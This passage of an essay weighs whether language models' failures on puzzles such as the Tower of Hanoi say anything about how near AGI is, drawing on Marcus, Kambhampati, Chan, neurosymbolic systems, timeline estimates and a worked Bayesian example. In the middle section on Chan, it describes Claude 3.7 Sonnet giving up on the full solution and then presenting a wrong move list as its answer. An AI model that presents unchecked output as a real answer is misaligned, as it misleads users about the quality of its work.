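Other definitions refer to work. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An employee who had to solve a large Tower of Hanoi could write a program, so a model's failure to do it by hand matters here only if it predicts failure at real jobs. Puzzles may be a poor guide to job performance in either direction, since a model could also solve every puzzle and still run a shop badly. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, lists the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world work as one of the four biggest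 unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

### Marcus's ideal and the human baseline

Marcus wants AGI to combine human adaptability with machine reliability. By that standard, a system that forgets to carry the one in addition is not AGI, even though people sometimes forget too. He would not trust such a system with global infrastructure.

On this definition, an AGI must be as reliable as a calculator. No person meets that standard, since everyone makes slips in long calculations. That answers the objection that people also fail with eight discs, because a system can match most people and still fall short. But it also weakens the comparison with children, because an unreliable model would fail the standard whether or not a seven-year-old could solve the puzzle.

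Marcus could keep his comparison with a child if he separated the two parts of his ideal, adaptability and reliability, and tested each on its own. A child who quickly learns a new game is a good standard for adaptability, which a small, unfamiliar puzzle would test. A conventional program is a good standard for reliability, which a long list of moves would test. The eight-disc Tower of Hanoi tests only reliability, yet Marcus introduced it with an example of adaptability.

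Marcus's ideal also makes it harder to justify testing language models without tools, because a model that can write and run programs is an attempt at the combination he wants. He would reply that such systems are not yet reliable or general enough, but a test that forbids programs can't show whether he is right.

| Definition of AGI | Does failure to list 255 moves rule a system out? | Which puzzle failure would count against it? |
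|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in acquiring new skills | No, because the skill is not new | Needing far more practice than people to learn a simple rule |
| A well-educated adult's abilities | Probably not, because many such adults might fail | Failing small planning puzzles that most adults solve |
| Economically valuable work | No, if workers may use programs | One that predicts failure at real jobs |
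| Human adaptability with machine reliability | Yes, if the system still fails with its usual tools | Failing either a new small puzzle or a long routine one |

### The case that more training will not fix it

A defect in one system is a limit of the whole approach only if developers can't fix it. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the introduction to a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, gives three conditions for such a limit: language models must be fundamentally incapable of some kind of reasoning, greater scale must not solve the problem, at least for the next couple of tenfold increases, and surrounding software must not work around it. If all three hold, dangerous AGI is at least one major breakthrough away.

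Marcus made his fullest case for a lasting limit in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, where he answers these objections:

| Objection to the Apple study | Marcus's reply |
|---|---|
| People fail at long puzzles too | We expect machines to do things we can't, and companies promised an AGI that would revolutionise the world |
| The answers were too long for the models to write | Eight discs fit within the limit, and a well-written symbolic program generally has no such problem |
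| An intern wrote the study | She shared the lead with a researcher who has a doctorate, and the quality of the work is what matters |
| Bigger models might do better | They might, but nobody knows in advance how big a model a problem needs |
| Models can solve the puzzles with code | Code is symbolic, so this supports combining neural networks with symbolic programs |
| There are only four puzzles, and one is imperfect | The results agree with dozens of earlier studies |
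| We already knew that these models generalise poorly | Then we have little reason to think they lead to AGI |

His best argument is his reply about bigger models. Some models solved the puzzle with six discs but failed by eight, so their success with six gave a false impression of mastery. A larger model might solve it with eight but still fail at a size nobody has tried, or on a slightly different puzzle. Users would then have to test every case that matters to them.

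A conventional program avoids this problem because its author can prove that it works at every size. The recursive method correctly moves one disc. If it correctly moves n − 1 discs, it also correctly moves n, because the only other step is to move the largest disc. It therefore works for any number of discs. A language model's score on a set of puzzles can't prove that the model works at every size. But people can't prove this about their own reasoning either, so the argument shows that models fall short of Marcus's ideal without showing that they are less adaptable than people.

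In a message that Marcus published, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who helped create PlanBench, wrote that language models do not reliably learn any single underlying algorithm. He thinks of reasoning models as learning to approximate an algorithm's steps over longer and longer stretches of working.

A solver that had learned the Tower of Hanoi algorithm could apply it to any number of discs, apart from slips. One that only approximates the algorithm might get the steps right for five or six discs but make mistakes at eight. More training could raise that limit to ten or twelve discs without removing it. According to Marcus, Kambhampati's studies also found that models' written reasoning doesn't always match what they do, and that a wrong answer can follow reasoning that looks correct. If so, a model that explains the algorithm correctly may not be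 following it.

Kambhampati's account fits the early collapses and allows for the later progress on planning problems, because it predicts that models will handle longer solutions over time. Rising scores are therefore a poor test of it. A better test would be to enlarge a puzzle until a new model fails, then check whether its errors look like occasional slips or a sudden loss of the method.

Even if he is right, language models could still be part of an AGI. Kambhampati himself said the limit was "not a complete deal killer" for using them. Meyerson and colleagues' program solved the puzzle with 20 discs by having its small model follow the algorithm for only one move at a time.

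### The case against a general claim

In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan (2025) objects to inferring general limits on reasoning from failures on toy problems. He places the Apple study in a sixty-year series of claims about what neural networks fundamentally cannot do.

One of the earliest concerned a function called exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer cannot compute it. The proof is short. Suppose the network multiplies its inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t. It would then need all of the following:

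- With both inputs 0, the output is 0, so t ≥ 0.
- With only the first input 1, the output is 1, so w₁ > t.
- With only the second input 1, the output is 1, so w₂ > t.
- With both inputs 1, the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The middle two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights can work.

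A two-layer network can easily compute XOR. One unit in the first layer detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the second layer outputs 1 if only the first unit is active. Minsky and Papert's proof is correct, but it applies only to single-layer networks. Chan argues that a true limit in a simple setting is often a poor guide to what researchers will build next.

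The Apple study reports measurements on particular models and offers no such proof. When Chan repeated its Tower of Hanoi test with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens, then gave a wrong list of moves without reasoning about them. He interprets the shorter reasoning as good judgement about a tedious task. That seems generous, since a solver with good judgement would not present a wrong list as the answer, although the instructions did require a list of moves.

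Chan also rejects the assumption that a system either reasons or merely matches patterns. People catch balls without solving equations, and mathematicians rely on intuition as well as formal proof. He says he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without an error, and would write a program instead. He is more interested in how well a system's learned shortcuts work on problems that matter. He thinks models understand the puzzle because they can explain it and program a solution. But they could have learned both the explanation and the program from textbooks, so this is weaker evidence than he suggests.

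He concedes one result that helps the critics. Models seemed to do much better on the three-pair river crossing when he called it by a familiar name, such as jealous husbands, than when he used actors and agents. Claude sometimes gave the correct answer even though its working had failed to reach it, which suggests it had memorised the solution. The difference between the two versions is better evidence of poor generalisation than a slip in a list of 255 moves, because the puzzle was short and only the story had changed.

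Chan says anyone who claims a fundamental limit should have a proof or a strong empirical trend instead of a few toy examples. They should also explain why the limit matters despite what models already do well, such as writing software, and why it will survive researchers' efforts to remove it. He considers trouble with long texts, sensitivity to wording and unreliability better candidates for such a limit than failures on the Tower of Hanoi, though he expects researchers to keep reducing these problems too.

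Marcus's reply about converging evidence partly meets the demand for more than toy examples. He gives less support for the claim that the problem will survive further work. His main reason is that neural networks have generalised poorly since the 1990s, but models have overcome many particular failures in that time. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post from June 2024, describes a recurring pattern in which critics say that language models can never do something and the next version does it. That pattern is a reason for caution about such predictions, but it doesn't prove that every failure will disappear, since people tend to remember the most embarrassing failed predictions.

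### What counts as the same approach

By 2026, Marcus's argument depended increasingly on what counts as a language model. In April, his *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* gave that title to Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which a model writes and edits software. Marcus had often criticised Anthropic's models, but he didn't regard this praise as a change of mind. He argued that Claude Code is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with conventional symbolic programs. His evidence was leaked source code, including a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points.

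The file shows that Claude Code is more than a language model, but it doesn't establish Marcus's claim that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. To test that claim, researchers could run an older model inside the same program and the newer model inside a simpler one. Marcus reports no such comparison.

Marcus has somewhat better evidence from a physical version of the Tower of Hanoi. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University experiment with models that control a robot from images and instructions. The best of these models succeeded in 34% of attempts with three blocks, compared with 95% for a hybrid system that combined a neural network with a symbolic planner. The hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts with four blocks, a version that was new to it, while the models without a planner never finished. The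 hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

Marcus sees this as vindicating the Apple study. It does support his view that a symbolic planner can help a network generalise. But the planner was built for this purpose, as he acknowledges, and such a planner should be good at a puzzle with explicit rules. Robot-control models also differ from the reasoning models that Apple tested, and they can fail by misjudging a grip as well as by choosing the wrong move.

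Marcus still holds that pure language models will not achieve AGI without symbolic techniques, as Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) summarises his position. He may be right, but if products like Claude Code already include such techniques, we can no longer use his claim to predict whether the companies that make them will succeed. To rule out AGI from these companies, a critic would have to show that systems combining the two will fail too.

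Other people have revised their views of what models can do without saying anything about AGI. In March 2026, Willison quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem Knuth had been working on for several weeks. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". His example shows that a model can be useful to an expert whether or not it is on the way to AGI. Willison made a similar point about the Apple study in 2025, and Marcus replied that he could accept that models have some use and still dispute claims that AGI is imminent.

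### Whether AGI is far off

Even if language models can never become AGI, researchers could find another approach that gets there soon. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to estimate how long that might take.

The post uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has already lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. If nine years have passed without an equally important advance, the rule gives an even chance of one within the next nine. One formula that matches the post's estimates is

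P = t / (a + t),

where a is the number of years since the last such advance and P is the probability of another within t years. With a = 9, the probability reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, a is 16, and the probability reaches 25% after a little over five years.

The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance like the transformer will take more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that one like deep learning will take more than 48. So the post's argument is a good reply to someone certain that AGI is far off, but it doesn't show that AGI is near.

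The estimate also depends on which discoveries the author chose to count, and on the assumption that one more would be enough. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. The author expects the next step to be faster, because companies already have the computing power to scale up a promising method quickly. If it took five years again, the 25% point for an advance like the transformer would move from three years to eight.

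Marcus does make claims about pace in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. He forecasts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and says many people would agree that scaling has reached diminishing returns. The argument needs premises like these, which rest on evidence about products and research rather than on the Tower of Hanoi. They are also compatible with a 25% chance of a new approach within three to five years, and someone could accept Marcus's forecast and still expect AGI in the early 2030s.

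### An illustrative calculation

A failure that proves nothing about AGI may still change how likely it is that AGI is near. The size of the change depends on how much more often such failures would happen if AGI were far off than if it were near. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Imagine someone who gives even odds that AGI is near, perhaps within ten years, or far. They think models would fail a certain puzzle today with probability 0.9 if AGI is far and 0.6 if it is near. The models fail. The probability that AGI is far becomes

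(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

They also think that, after such a failure, newer models would solve the puzzle within 18 months with probability 0.3 if AGI is far and 0.8 if it is near. If that happens, the probability that AGI is far becomes

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 36%.

If the puzzle remains unsolved, the probabilities to use are 0.7 and 0.2, and the result is 84%.

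| What the person has learned | Probability that AGI is far |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Models fail the puzzle | 60% |
| Models fail it, then solve it within 18 months | 36% |
| Models fail it and still can't solve it after 18 months | 84% |

With these numbers, whether the models later succeed matters more than their initial failure. Suppose someone became 60% confident that AGI is far when the models failed. Once the models succeed, that person should be less confident that AGI is far than they were before they heard about the puzzle.

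A model might also succeed because its developers trained it for this puzzle, and Marcus points out that outsiders can't tell when developers have trained a model for a particular problem. If such training were easy, the probability of success within 18 months might be 0.7 even if AGI is far off. The final figure would then be about 57% instead of 36%, so the success would barely count as evidence.

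### What makes a failure more informative

In the calculation, the failure was only 1.5 times as likely if AGI was far away as if it was near (0.9/0.6). A failure is more informative when this ratio is larger, which mostly happens when the failure would be surprising in a system close to AGI. Failing a short puzzle that most people solve under the same conditions is more surprising than making one mistake in 255 moves. A failure is also harder to explain away if it remains when the model has its usual tools, enough room to work and clear instructions, or if it persists through several generations of models despite their developers' attempts to fix it.

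Several failures can be stronger evidence than one, as Marcus says when he appeals to converging evidence, but only if they have different causes. Four independent failures, each 1.5 times as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near, would multiply the odds that it is far off by about 5 (1.5⁴), raising a 50% probability to about 84%. If all four happened because the models had to write long answers without tools and a single error counted as failure, they would be close to one piece of evidence, and the probability would rise only to about 60%. The failures on Apple's four puzzles fall in between. The puzzles shared a format and a scoring rule, but the models failed at river crossings after a few moves and at the Tower of Hanoi after many.

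A publicised failure is also weak evidence if critics tried many puzzles to find it. Suppose they try 50 different puzzles and publicise any that a model fails. A model close to AGI that fails each puzzle with probability 0.05 will still fail at least one 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). A weaker model that fails each with probability 0.2 is almost certain to fail at least one. One publicised failure would therefore raise a 50% probability that AGI is far away to only about 52%. The number of puzzles failed would be far more useful, since the stronger model would fail two or three on average and the weaker one about ten.
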